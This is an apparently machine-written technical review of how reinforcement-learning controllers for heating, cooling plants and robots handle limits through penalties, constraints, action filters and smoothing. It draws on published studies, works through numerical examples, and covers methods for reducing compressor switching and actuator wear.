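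In simulations of two growing seasons, yield was 4.7% higher than with the best existing method. Yield per unit of irrigation water rose by 5.6% in one season and 5.1% in the other. If both comparisons use the same method, total water use fell by less than 1%, since $1.047/1.056 \approx 0.991$. Most of the gain in yield per unit of water therefore came from the larger crop, so a grower who has to pump less water would also need to check total water use.

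## Choosing between penalties and limits

A *penalty* is a negative term inside the reward. Penalizing water use makes an agent use less water, but does not keep the season's total below any particular figure, because the agent will accept the penalty whenever it gains more reward than it loses. If a grower's licence allows only 20 inches a year, the designer can include that figure as a *constraint*, a limit imposed separately from the reward, which a larger crop is not meant to offset.

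### Three ways to heat a building

In this example with invented numbers, an agent chooses among three heating policies for a week. Discomfort is the number of hours when the building is too cold. The totals in the last two columns are the energy used plus 5 kWh per hour of discomfort, and the agent picks the policy with the lowest total.

| Policy | Energy | Discomfort | Total, ordinary week | Total, cold week |
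|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 kWh | 0 hours | 100 | 200 |
| B | 80 kWh | 2 hours | 90 | 170 |
| C | 60 kWh | 8 hours | 100 | 160 |

In an ordinary week, the agent picks B. A cold week doubles every policy's energy use but leaves the discomfort unchanged. The agent then picks C, which leaves the occupants cold for eight hours instead of two, because each hour of discomfort now saves twice as much energy for the same penalty. A limit of two hours rules out C in both weeks, so the agent picks B, which uses less energy than A.

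A better penalty would also have worked. The agent picks B in the ordinary week at any penalty between 3.3 and 10 kWh per hour, and in the cold week at any between 6.7 and 20, so it picks B in both weeks at a penalty of 8. But the designer has to find that overlap, and a new boiler or a colder winter could move it, whereas the two-hour limit is already the result the owner wants.

### A price that adjusts itself

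Constrained reinforcement learning states the problem as

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le b$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total of the quantity to be limited, such as hours of discomfort, and $b$ is the limit. The usual training method combines the two in a formula called the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - b\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

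With the *multiplier* $\lambda$ held fixed, this is an ordinary penalty of $\lambda$ per unit. The Lagrangian method also changes $\lambda$ during training. The program runs the current policy, estimates $J_C$, and updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(J_C - b)\bigr)$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The price goes up while the policy exceeds the limit and down when there is room to spare, and the maximum stops it from turning into a bonus. The program then improves the policy at the new price and repeats both steps.

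This example reuses the cold week, with a limit of two hours, $\beta = 0.5$ and a penalty weight that starts at zero. For simplicity, we assume the agent always finds the best of the three policies.

| Round | Price λ | Policy chosen | Hours over the limit | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | C | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | C | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | C | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | B | 0 | 9 |

In an ordinary week, the same procedure stops at a penalty weight of 6. Training used the designer's limit to find a weight for each kind of week.

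The designer still has to choose $\beta$, but a wide range of values may work. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, tested this on a classification task where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as values of $\beta$, 15 did. At the target, the Lagrangian method was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight. The grid was coarse, and they acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good weight. The task was also not a control problem, so the result supports the general argument more than any claim about buildings.

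### A compromise that no weight selects

Suppose a policy D replaces B, using 85 kWh and leaving the building cold for five hours. At a penalty of $p$ kWh per cold hour, the totals in an ordinary week are 100 for A, $85 + 5p$ for D and $60 + 8p$ for C. D beats A only if $p$ is below 3, and beats C only if $p$ is above 8.3. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so the agent always chooses A or C. With a limit of five cold hours in any week, the agent chooses D, because C breaks the limit and A uses more energy.

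Ramirez and colleagues prove the same result for a smooth problem, where the goal is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. With a penalty weight below 1, the best solution exceeds the limit. With a weight above 1, it reduces $\sin x$ to zero, far below the limit.

A limit on *average* discomfort would not select D either, which weakens this objection to penalties. An agent that ran C in five weeks out of eight and A in the other three would average five hours of discomfort and only 75 kWh, which is better than D if the owner cares only about averages. If the occupants would not tolerate a week with eight cold hours, the limit has to apply to each week separately.

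Lagrangian training can also get stuck here. When the multiplier is just below 5, the agent chooses C and the multiplier rises, but when it is just above 5, the agent chooses A and the multiplier falls. The agent therefore alternates between C and A without ever trying D. The plain update also failed to converge on the smooth problem. It converged once the researchers damped the changes in the multiplier, but this added another setting to tune.

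A simpler remedy is to penalise only the hours beyond five, at $q$ kWh each. The totals become 100 for A, 85 for D and $60 + 3q$ for C, so D has the lowest total for any $q$ above 8.3. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism. The agent does need to observe how many cold hours there have been so far that week, or it can't tell whether the next one will be penalised.

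### Averages, filters and early endings

The expected total in the constrained problem is an average over everything that happens in training, including the weather. Suppose half the training weeks are ordinary and half are cold, and the limit is an average of five hours of discomfort a week. The agent can meet it by choosing B in the ordinary weeks and C in the cold ones, which means eight hours of discomfort in every cold week. A limit on the average therefore does almost nothing to protect a pipe that must not freeze. A grower's agent could likewise average 20 inches of water over many simulated seasons but use 26 in a dry one, which the licence forbids.

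An *action filter* is a program that checks each action before it reaches the plant, at every step, and removes or replaces any that breaks a rule. It can enforce a rule about the action itself, such as a maximum pump speed, with certainty. To enforce a rule about a result, such as a maximum room temperature, it has to predict the action's effect, so it is only as reliable as that prediction.

van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues (2026), in *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning*, divide their rules along this line. No input to their simulated greenhouse may leave its range or change by more than 10% of its maximum in one step. Departures from the desired climate only incur a penalty, which makes sense because a heatwave can push the climate out of range whatever the controller does.

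They note that reinforcement learning usually handles limits through penalties that need careful tuning. *Model predictive control* handles them explicitly: at each step it uses a model of the system to plan ahead within the limits, carries out the first action and plans again. Their combined controller takes a trained agent's plan for the next hour, tries to improve it with predictive control, and uses whichever of the two plans scores better. On 25 weather records that the agent had not trained on, it scored 54% higher than the agent alone and 80% higher than predictive control alone. Each test covered only one simulated day, but tomatoes take weeks to develop.

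A filter also lets engineers change a limit after training. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) uses one set of limits while a robot is trained and allows a different set when it is deployed.

The third method ends the training episode when the agent breaks a limit, either always or with some probability. This deters the agent because it loses the rewards it would have earned later. If the rest of the episode is worth 100 points, a 5% chance of ending it means an average loss of 5 points, which outweighs a gain of 3 from exceeding a torque limit. If the rest is worth only 40 points, the average loss is 2 and the agent breaks the limit. Ending the episode is therefore also a penalty, and its size depends on the other rewards.

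Ending an episode when the agent breaks a limit can reward the violation instead of penalizing it. Many building rewards are always negative because they subtract energy and discomfort. An agent that expects to lose 500 points by the end of the day could avoid that loss by breaking a limit at once. Chervonyi and colleagues ended the episode in their chiller simulator when 0 or 3 chillers were running, but they avoided this problem because their reward was always positive. A designer with a negative reward can add a positive constant at every step or apply a large penalty when a violation ends the episode. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) observes that earlier robotics work had not examined how episode endings interact with the reward terms.

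### Filtering actions in two chiller plants

The fullest account of limits on working equipment is still Luo and colleagues' 2022 paper on a trial by DeepMind, Google and Trane, in which an agent called BCOOLER controlled two cooling plants. One plant served several university buildings, and the other served a mixed-use commercial building. Because the reward counted only the plant's energy use, all the managers' other requirements had to be expressed as 59 limits on the agent's 12-number action and 24 limits on later measurements.

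The action included the water temperature of each chiller (40 to 52 °F) and the number of pumps. A typical limit on a measurement kept the supply water at or below 45 °F. Other limits were long formulas that combined readings from several sensors with values the managers might change.

Every five minutes, the program went through four steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all the action limits.
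2. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value of each limited measurement.
3. It discarded any combination whose predicted measurement, plus the standard deviation among the ten predictions, went over a limit.
4. It chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding the standard deviation, so that doubtful savings counted for less. In 5% of cases it instead tried a promising but uncertain combination, to collect data.

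The third step can favour a warmer setting if its predicted temperature is less uncertain. With a limit of 45 °F, a setting predicted to reach 44.6 °F with a standard deviation of 0.2 °F passes, because the two add up to 44.8 °F, while one predicted to reach 44.3 °F with a standard deviation of 0.9 °F fails, because the total is 45.2 °F.

The managers would accept small violations of the measurement limits, so a penalty would normally be suitable, but the team found it very hard to get penalty values. A manager can say that 46 °F water is too warm, but setting a penalty also requires knowing how many kilowatt-hours of savings would make it acceptable, and then 23 more such numbers for the other measurements. The team also expected that a network trained to output actions directly would need careful tuning of all these trade-offs, which was one reason it searched through candidate actions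 instead.

Limits also caused problems, because in some control steps the filter removed every candidate action. Suppose one rule requires three chillers on a hot day, another requires at least 1,000 gallons per minute through each, and a third caps the total at 2,500. Each rule looks reasonable, but three chillers would need at least 3,000 gallons per minute, so no action satisfies all three. Control returned to Trane's own controller when BCOOLER had no action left or broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount. Staff could also switch the agent off at any time.

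The team traced each deadlock to the conflicting limits, then worked out with Trane and the managers which of those limits the plant needed and relaxed the rest. They found other unnecessary limits by comparing the two controllers' decisions. Trane's controller had sometimes taken actions that BCOOLER would have chosen but was not allowed to, so the written list of limits was stricter than the practice it was supposed to describe.

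The savings of about 9% and 13% come from the three-month trials in which BCOOLER and Trane's controller ran on alternate days. The team dropped the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER met the measurement limits about as often as Trane's controller, and both broke some limits that the team had set too tightly.

The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, when the machines had capacity to spare. The trials fell between the warm and cool seasons, so the savings might be smaller over a full summer. On the other hand, the team had tuned Trane's controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. They had no time to test the parts of BCOOLER separately, so nobody knows how much the filter contributed.

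A limit on a measurement can also be a proxy. At one point, a sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, because the supply sensor would then read 45 °F, exactly the limit. This saved energy and was fine as long as the supply sensor was accurate. If that sensor had been reading 2 °F too low, the same behaviour would have sent out water at 47 °F with no recorded violation.

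### Later deployments

Trane bought BrainBox AI, a maker of autonomous building controls, in January 2025, according to ACHR News' *Trane Technologies Launches BrainBox AI Lab*. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025) reports that BrainBox AI's software cut energy use by nearly 15% at three grocery fulfilment centres, more than twice the target. This is the companies' own figure. Software can adjust heating and cooling autonomously without reinforcement learning, so we cannot use the figure to judge whether savings like BCOOLER's last.

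*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) compares an agent with a rule-based controller for the chillers of an Australian university. The agent got about 10% more cooling from each unit of electricity. It also broke the lower limit on chiller load more often than the rule-based controller, for short periods when the campus needed little cooling. The paper still reports that the agent kept within the limits better overall. An engineer worried about chillers running at very low load would want separate results for each limit.

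*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, includes a filter for thermal and power limits in its plan for moving from simulation to a working site.

### A safety certificate for eight houses

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (August 2026) instead train a policy with an ordinary penalty, then try to prove that it stays within limits. They simulate eight small houses in Morocco that share one outdoor heat-pump unit. Every ten minutes, the agent sets a heating and a cooling temperature for each house. The reward is the negative weighted sum of energy use and discomfort, with a comfort range of 20 to 26 °C.

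| Controller | Energy per year | Time with any house outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 8,330 kWh | 46.6% |
| PPO | 8,126 kWh | 15.4% |
| SAC | 6,034 kWh | 37.8% |

The learning algorithm made a large difference. SAC cut energy use by 27.6% but left one crowded house 10,713 degree-hours outside the range, an average of 1.2 degrees over the year. PPO cut energy use by 2.4% and reduced the violations by two thirds.

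The certificate relies on similar situations leading to similar temperatures. The researchers recorded the policy in the simulator and calculated a buffer, the most by which the next temperature could differ from that in the nearest recorded case. It is the sum of four products:

$$\text{buffer} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i\, d_i$$

Each sensitivity $s_i$ limits how much the next temperature can change when one kind of input changes. The policy's sensitivity combines how sharply the policy reacts with how strongly its settings affect the temperature. Each $d_i$ is meant to be the greatest distance between a possible situation and the nearest recorded one. The buffer totals 0.997 °C, with 0.372 °C from the current temperatures, 0.332 °C from the policy's reactions, 0.277 °C from other conditions such as weather and occupancy, and 0.016 °C from disturbances. If every recorded temperature lies at least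 that far inside the comfort range, roughly between 21 and 25 °C, a house that starts within the range should stay there.

Ziadi and colleagues report a safety margin of 2.003 °C. This is the comfort range's half-width of 3 °C minus the buffer. It does not mean that the houses stay two degrees away from the limits.

The certificate covers a separately trained policy whose reward put 99% of the weight on comfort, not the PPO policy in the table, and the paper gives no energy figure for that separate policy. The proof needs recorded temperatures between about 21 and 25 °C, but the reported check shows only that they stayed between 20 and 26 °C. The researchers used the network's weights to calculate how sharply the policy reacts, but they took the building's sensitivities as the largest values found in the data, and the true sensitivities may be larger.

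A more basic problem is that the researchers measured the distance from each recorded point to its nearest neighbour, which can be small even when the records leave a wide range uncovered. Readings of 21.00, 21.01, 24.99 and 25.00 °C are all within 0.01 °C of a neighbour, yet a house at 23 °C is almost two degrees from the nearest reading.

The simulator is also idealised. Its occupants follow a fixed daily schedule, and it omits manufacturers' restrictions on heating some rooms while cooling others, which a shared outdoor unit may not be able to do freely. A real unit might fail to carry out the policy's commands, and in that case the certificate would not apply.

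### Limits for walking robots

Some robotics work compares penalties and limits more directly. *ECO* trained a 70 cm humanoid to walk with each method. It first tried nine energy penalties between 0.001 and 0.1, but the small ones barely reduced energy use and the large ones made the robot fall. It then replaced the penalty with a limit of 60 J for a 24-second walk, or 2.5 W on average, enforced through Lagrangian training. Energy use settled at the limit during training without making the robot unstable. On the real robot, this policy used less than half the energy of the one trained with a penalty.

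The researchers found the 60 J limit by search rather than taking it from a battery specification. They started from the energy use of the penalty-trained policy, and finding a workable limit took about four hours for each walking speed. They still had to tune a number, but it had a physical meaning.

Anyone copying the method should check two details. The printed update for $\lambda$ has a minus sign before the step size, which would weaken the penalty when the robot exceeds the limit. The paper's statement of the problem requires a plus. The printed formula also discounts energy use by 10% for each time step into the future, at 100 steps a second, whereas the 60 J figure is the undiscounted total for the whole walk.

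*ECO* limited only energy and symmetry of movement, because adding more limits made the humanoid's training less stable. It left other concerns, such as self-collision, as penalties. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) relies much more on limits for another two-legged robot. It rewards the robot only for following the commanded velocity and uses limits for safety, posture and gait. The best number of limits probably depends on the training method. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* argues that Lagrangian methods become unstable as limits are added, partly because they usually need an extra network to predict each limited quantity. It argues that randomly ending episodes, by contrast, can handle many limits with little overhead.

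*LoComposition* (2026) combines the two approaches for a four-legged robot by treating operational limits as constraints and keeping energy use in the reward, where it shapes the gait. None of these methods rules out violations. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), which adapts the penalty weights while a robot learns, states that reinforcement learning cannot guarantee that the robot will stay within physical limits during or after training.

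### When a penalty is the better choice

A designer can add a penalty to the reward as a single term and then train with any standard algorithm. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often good enough, and that it is the more natural choice for a preference with no clear threshold.

Penalties also respond to small differences. A fourth heating policy might use 65 kWh and leave the building cold for 2.1 hours. Under a two-hour limit, the agent rejects it in favour of B, which uses 15 kWh more to avoid six minutes of discomfort. With a penalty of 5 kWh per cold hour, the agent picks the new policy. A limit also treats zero and two cold hours the same, so the agent has no reason to do better than required.

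A penalty also can't leave the agent without a permitted action. In a week so cold that the boiler can't keep discomfort below three hours, no policy meets the two-hour limit. The multiplier then keeps rising until energy use hardly matters, whereas an agent with a fixed penalty still weighs energy against comfort. Ramirez and colleagues point out that an endlessly rising multiplier is at least a useful warning.

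A limit is better than a penalty when someone outside the project has set the number, as in a licence or warranty, or when a single violation does lasting harm. A limit also makes it easier to see what a change means. Raising a limit from two hours of discomfort to four is clearly a decision about the occupants, but lowering a penalty weight from 8 to 5 can look like routine tuning, even if it has the same effect.

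Most plants need both. For a building, a reasonable division might be:

| Quantity | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Price in the reward | Every kilowatt-hour costs money, and no amount is forbidden |
| Room temperature | Penalty that grows outside the comfort range | Small departures matter little, and extreme weather may make some unavoidable |
| Pump speed | Filter on the action | The program can enforce the maker's maximum with certainty |
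| Water temperature in a coil that could freeze | Filter on the predicted temperature, with a separate cut-off switch | One failure can burst the coil, and the prediction may be wrong |

The designer should also decide beforehand which limits take priority when they conflict. If frost protection requires more heat than a power limit allows, the program needs either a rule that puts frost protection first or a baseline controller that can take over.

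## Preventing rapid switching and wear of actuators

A controller can stay within every temperature and power limit while switching a compressor on and off all day. Each start strains the machine, but the damage appears months later, far beyond the agent's horizon. Luo and colleagues addressed this with a two-hour limit on chiller switching. There are several other remedies, and the right one depends partly on why the agent switches so often.

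### Why agents jump between extremes

Suppose a heater's output $u$ can take any value from 0 to 1, and both comfort and electricity use are proportional to $u$. In a cold room, full output earns 3 points for comfort and loses 2 for electricity use, so the reward is $3u - 2u = u$ and the best output is 1. Once the room is warm, full output earns only 1 point for comfort, so the reward is $u - 2u = -u$ and the best output is 0. The heater therefore runs at full power until the room is warm, stops, and starts again when the room cools.

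If the electricity charge is $2u^2$ instead, the best output is 0.75 in the cold room and 0.25 in the warmer one, so the heater turns down gradually.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, analyse the general case, for systems whose rate of change depends linearly on the action. Let the action $a$ lie between −1 and 1, and let $m$ be the future reward gained per unit of action. The best action maximises $ma$ minus the charge. Apart from exact ties, this gives:

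| Charge for acting | Best action |
|---|---|
| None | −1 or 1, depending on the sign of $m$ |
| $\lvert a\rvert$ | 0 if $m$ is between −1 and 1, otherwise −1 or 1 |
| $a^2$ | $m/2$, or the nearest end of the range if $m/2$ lies outside it |

Engineers call control that uses only the two extremes *bang-bang control*.

Inertia also makes switching hard for the agent to detect. Shamass (2026) points out in *ZAPS-DA* that a heavy vehicle responds almost identically to a smooth command and to a jittery one with the same average. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer the smooth command.

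### High scores from extreme actions

Seyde and colleagues tested how much agents need action values between the minimum and maximum. In four learning algorithms, they replaced the usual policies with ones that could choose only those two extremes. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, the restricted policies generally scored about as well as the originals. The unrestricted policies also learned to use mostly extreme actions on several tasks.

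The rewards help explain this. Six of the eight tasks that Seyde and colleagues list have no penalty for action. One of the other two is to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it. The restricted policy managed this but kept incurring the penalty, because it could not make the small movements that hold a pole steady.

A high score on most of these tasks therefore shows that the simulated robot moved as required, but not that a real motor would survive the commands. An engineer choosing an algorithm for a heat pump would need to measure switching separately.

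A penalty on actions can also lead an agent to do nothing, as an energy penalty can with a walking robot. The unrestricted policies did nothing in experiments that combined rare rewards with a penalty on large actions.

### Five remedies

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on action change | Subtracts reward for each change | The agent may put up with a disturbance to avoid paying |
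| Smoothness term in training | Pulls the policy's successive outputs together | Less precise control |
| Low-pass filter | Averages the commands on their way to the actuator | Delay |
| Slower decisions | Lets the agent act less often | Late reaction to disturbances |
| Minimum on and off times | Blocks early switching | Heating or cooling that nobody needs yet |

### Charging for changes

A heater that alternates between 0 and 1 every five minutes uses the same energy as one that stays at 0.5, so a linear energy penalty is the same for both. Subtracting $k\,\lvert u_t - u_{t-1}\rvert$ from the reward at each step penalizes only the alternating heater, which changes 12 times an hour and so loses $12k$ an hour. If alternating earned 3 more points an hour for comfort, $k$ would have to exceed 0.25 for the steady heater to score higher.

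Squaring the change penalizes one large movement more than several small ones that cover the same distance. Going from 0 to 1 in ten equal steps incurs a total penalty of $k$ under the absolute form, the same as a single jump. Under the squared form, the jump still incurs $k$, but the ten steps incur only $0.1k$. The squared form suits a gearbox that sudden jerks can damage, while the absolute form suits a valve whose seal wears with the distance it travels.

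As with a peak-demand charge, the agent has to observe what the charge depends on, which here is its previous action.

A high $k$ makes the agent slow to respond. When the sun comes out, cutting the heat by half incurs a penalty of $0.5k$, and the agent will let the room overheat until the discomfort it expects to avoid outweighs that penalty. In a test by Seyde and colleagues on a simulated four-legged robot, penalties on the size and change of actions made movement smoother but could lower the score on the original task. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that such penalties can even increase oscillation when rewards are rare.

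### A price for each compressor start

For a compressor, the designer can penalize only starts. In *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) divided a replacement cost of about €2,000 by a rated life of about 150,000 starts to get €0.0133 per start. They included this cost as a penalty in the reward for a simulated house with a heat pump, with an extra penalty for restarting within an hour. The agent set the compressor's capacity, from 0 to 1, every 15 minutes.

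They trained two algorithms on this reward and tested both for 14 days in a peak heating period and 14 in a typical one.

| Controller | Starts per day, peak | Starts per day, typical |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in controller | 1.07 | 1.50 |
| SAC | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 4.29 | 2.64 |

SAC kept the compressor running and varied its capacity. PPO switched between off and full power, and left the house colder than SAC did.

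Improving comfort with SAC cost more in the milder, typical period than at the peak. At the peak, SAC reduced discomfort by 91% and raised the energy cost by 11.5%. In the typical period, it reduced discomfort by 33%, but the reported costs rose from 0.413 to 0.631, or 53%.

Ahmed and colleagues calculate that the starts avoided at the peak were worth €0.20, twice the extra €0.10 spent on energy. That comparison is doubtful because their table gives the built-in controller's energy use as 3.5 kWh over 14 winter days, far too little for a whole house, so the figures are presumably per square metre. For a house of 100 m², the extra energy would then cost about €10, which a €0.20 saving in wear would not justify. The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether PPO underheated because it had learned badly or because the reward favoured underheating.

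SAC's zero starts also depended on a generous definition of when the compressor was running. The program counted it as running whenever the command exceeded 0.001, and SAC's command fell as low as that threshold. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that a real variable-speed compressor cannot run below 10–20% of its capacity. SAC's average command in the typical period was only 9.8%, so a real unit would probably have had to switch off at times or supply more heat than the agent commanded.

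### Smoothness terms in training

A charge in the reward affects the policy only through the agent's estimates of future reward, which may be poor. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, instead put the penalty directly into the formula that training maximises. Their method, CAPS, uses

$$J - \lambda_T\,\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\rVert - \lambda_S\,\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar s_t)\rVert$$

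where $J$ is the usual objective and $\pi(s)$ is the policy's action in state $s$. The temporal term, weighted by $\lambda_T$, penalises different actions at successive steps. The spatial term, weighted by $\lambda_S$, penalises different actions in $s_t$ and a slightly altered copy, $\bar s_t$, so that sensor noise has less effect.

The researchers flew the resulting policies on a real quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, and compared them with a conventional PID controller and with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller.

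| Controller | Average current | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 8.07 A | 5.01°/s |
| Neuroflight | 22.87 A | 5.19°/s |
| Temporal term only | 7.59 A | 7.82°/s |
| Spatial term only | 4.59 A | 14.85°/s |
| CAPS (both terms) | 4.86 A | 9.28°/s |

CAPS used 79% less current than Neuroflight and 40% less than PID, but followed the pilot's commands with almost twice the error of either. Mysore and colleagues considered this error acceptable for flight. The smoothness terms may not account for all of the saving, because the CAPS agents also trained on a simpler reward than Neuroflight.

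Smoothing can reduce accuracy more when a robot has to follow a fast-changing target. In *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), CAPS agents fluctuated least but followed a test path less accurately than agents trained with Grad-CAPS, a variant that penalises changes in the rate of movement and so does not penalise a steady ramp.

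Ahn and colleagues compared six smoothing methods on five simulated tasks. Their own method, CATS, keeps only the temporal term and steadily raises its weight from zero during training, so that the agent can learn the task before it has to move smoothly. A four-legged robot trained with SAC had an average return of 3,656 without smoothing, 2,572 with the penalty held at its final strength throughout, and 4,251 with the gradual increase. The constant penalty did produce smoother movement.

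CATS improved smoothness by 63% on average and added about 20% to training time, the smallest increase among the six methods in a timing test. The comparison somewhat favours CATS, because Ahn and colleagues tuned it for these tasks but took the settings for four of the other five methods from earlier work. They also found that the temporal term alone made policies less sensitive to sensor noise. But on the real quadrotor, the temporal term alone produced much noisier motor commands than both terms together, so a designer should test for noise before dropping the spatial term.

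Settings may not carry over between tasks. When Shamass tried CAPS in a driving simulator, the published weight made training diverge, but one roughly a hundred times smaller was usable. His alternative trains a second network to copy a smoothed version of the first network's actions. It reduced one measure of steering jitter 14.7-fold, compared with 3.2-fold for the best CAPS version.

Smoothing can also remove necessary actions. Shamass smoothed the throttle and brake command over 7 steps of 0.1 seconds each. When he widened the window to 17 steps, the crash rate rose from 0.15 to 0.39 because the car no longer braked sharply enough. Even the 7-step window led to somewhat more crashes than no smoothing. Shamass, an independent researcher working alone, did not test the method on a real vehicle.

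### Filtering the commands

A low-pass filter lets slow changes through and reduces fast ones. A simple version sends the actuator

$$y_t = (1-\alpha)\,y_{t-1} + \alpha u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the agent's command and a smaller $\alpha$ gives more smoothing. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the heater command that alternates between 0 and 1 becomes an output that moves between 0.44 and 0.56. But when the agent turns the heater from off to full power, the output needs 11 steps to pass 90%. With five-minute steps, the occupants wait 55 minutes.

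Shamass calculated that a moving average that smoothed the steering as much as his method does would lag by about 0.84 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 17 metres.

A filter added after training also changes how the plant responds to the agent. In a simple simulated task, Mysore and colleagues found that some filters caused overshoot and one caused a complete loss of control. The designer can avoid this mismatch between training and deployment by training with the filter in place and letting the agent observe recent commands. Mysore and colleagues had some success with this on simple tasks but could not make it work on the drone.

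### Minimum running times and switching allowances

A minimum on-time keeps a compressor running for a set period after it starts, unless a safety cut-out overrides it. *Holding the Cold* (2026), on industrial refrigeration, treats this as a hard constraint to prevent damage from repeated switching. Suppose the minimum is 20 minutes and a cold store needs only 12 minutes of cooling. The compressor then removes two thirds more heat than the store needs at that moment. Some of the extra cooling is useful because it delays the next start, but a colder room also gains heat faster. A minimum off-time can instead leave the store too warm. If somebody leaves the door open just after the compressor stops, the store warms up until the compressor is allowed to restart.

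An allowance of switches gives the agent more flexibility. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) models an industrial compressed-air system whose fixed-speed compressors have a manufacturer's limit on switches per hour. Each compressor has a counter of available switches that refills a little at every step, and the agent is penalised if it switches more often than the counter allows. With a limit of six an hour, for example, the counter would gain half a switch every five minutes. The agent can switch twice in quick succession when demand jumps, then switch less often later. The penalty discourages extra switches but doesn't prevent them, so a designer who needs to protect a warranty should block them instead.

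### Half-hour decisions in an occupied house

The simplest remedy is to have the agent act less often. An agent that acts every 30 minutes can change a command at most twice an hour, and if it switches a compressor directly, it can start the compressor at most once an hour. Mysore and colleagues observed that networks seem more prone to jitter when they act much faster than the system responds, so a longer interval may also make learning easier.

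The method suits underfloor heating because a heavy floor takes hours to warm up. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) tried intervals as short as five minutes in simulation and found no substantial improvement. They chose 30 minutes, partly to avoid frequent compressor starts.

They compared three ways of dividing control in a simulated house in Stockholm. The table shows the agent with the highest average reward for each one.

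| What the agent controls | Average discomfort | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Water temperature, 25–45 °C; valves adjust automatically | 0.32 °C | 317 W |
| Valves; water fixed at 35 °C | 0.39 °C | 336 W |
| Both | 0.30 °C | 343 W |

The differences are small. The researchers gave the agent control of both, partly because the real house would not have the simulator's automatic valves.

The reward was

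$$r = -\omega\lambda_P\,\frac{P}{\sqrt{1+C}} - (1-\omega)\lambda_C\,C$$

This is the usual weighted sum of power $P$ and average discomfort $C$, with energy weight $\omega$ and scaling constants $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_C$, except for the square root. The square root reduces the energy penalty when rooms are uncomfortable, so the agent can use more power to make them comfortable. At 3 degrees of discomfort, it halves the penalty.

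Manjavacas and colleagues used $\omega = 0.5$ in Stockholm and 0.75 for the real house. They report that preliminary tests showed lower energy use at 0.75 without a loss of comfort, but give no figures comparing the two. In their formula, discomfort reduces the energy penalty, so it can raise the reward even when power use stays the same. This flaw is more likely to matter at the higher weight. At the edge of the comfort range, it occurs when $\lambda_P P$ exceeds $2\lambda_C$ with $\omega = 0.5$, or about $0.67\lambda_C$ with $\omega = 0.75$.

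The trained agent controlled the heating in an occupied house in Madrid from 24 March to 5 April 2026. It kept the water near 34 °C and left most valves open most of the time. The paper reports that room temperatures left their comfort ranges by less than 1 °C. Sunshine heated some rooms to or above their upper limits even with the valves closed, which no heating controller could have prevented at that point.

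The valves received their commands over Wi-Fi. Because decisions were half an hour apart, a relay that lost its connection could leave its valve in the wrong position until the next decision.

The trial shows that an agent trained in simulation can run a real heating system for two weeks in mild weather. The researchers did not test a conventional controller in the house for comparison, and they did not report the number of compressor starts. They suggest that steady water temperatures could extend the heat pump's life, but a heat pump can start and stop many times while keeping the water at a constant 34 °C, especially when the house needs little heat. They leave a penalty for compressor starts to future work.

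### Fewer changes do not always mean less wear

Command changes are a proxy for wear, and another proxy can rank the same controllers in a different order. In the peak period of the heat-pump simulation, SAC changed its command by an average of 0.046 per step, more than twice the built-in controller's 0.021. A penalty on command changes would therefore favour the built-in controller, while a penalty on compressor starts would favour SAC. The right choice depends on whether varying the speed or restarting does more damage to that compressor.

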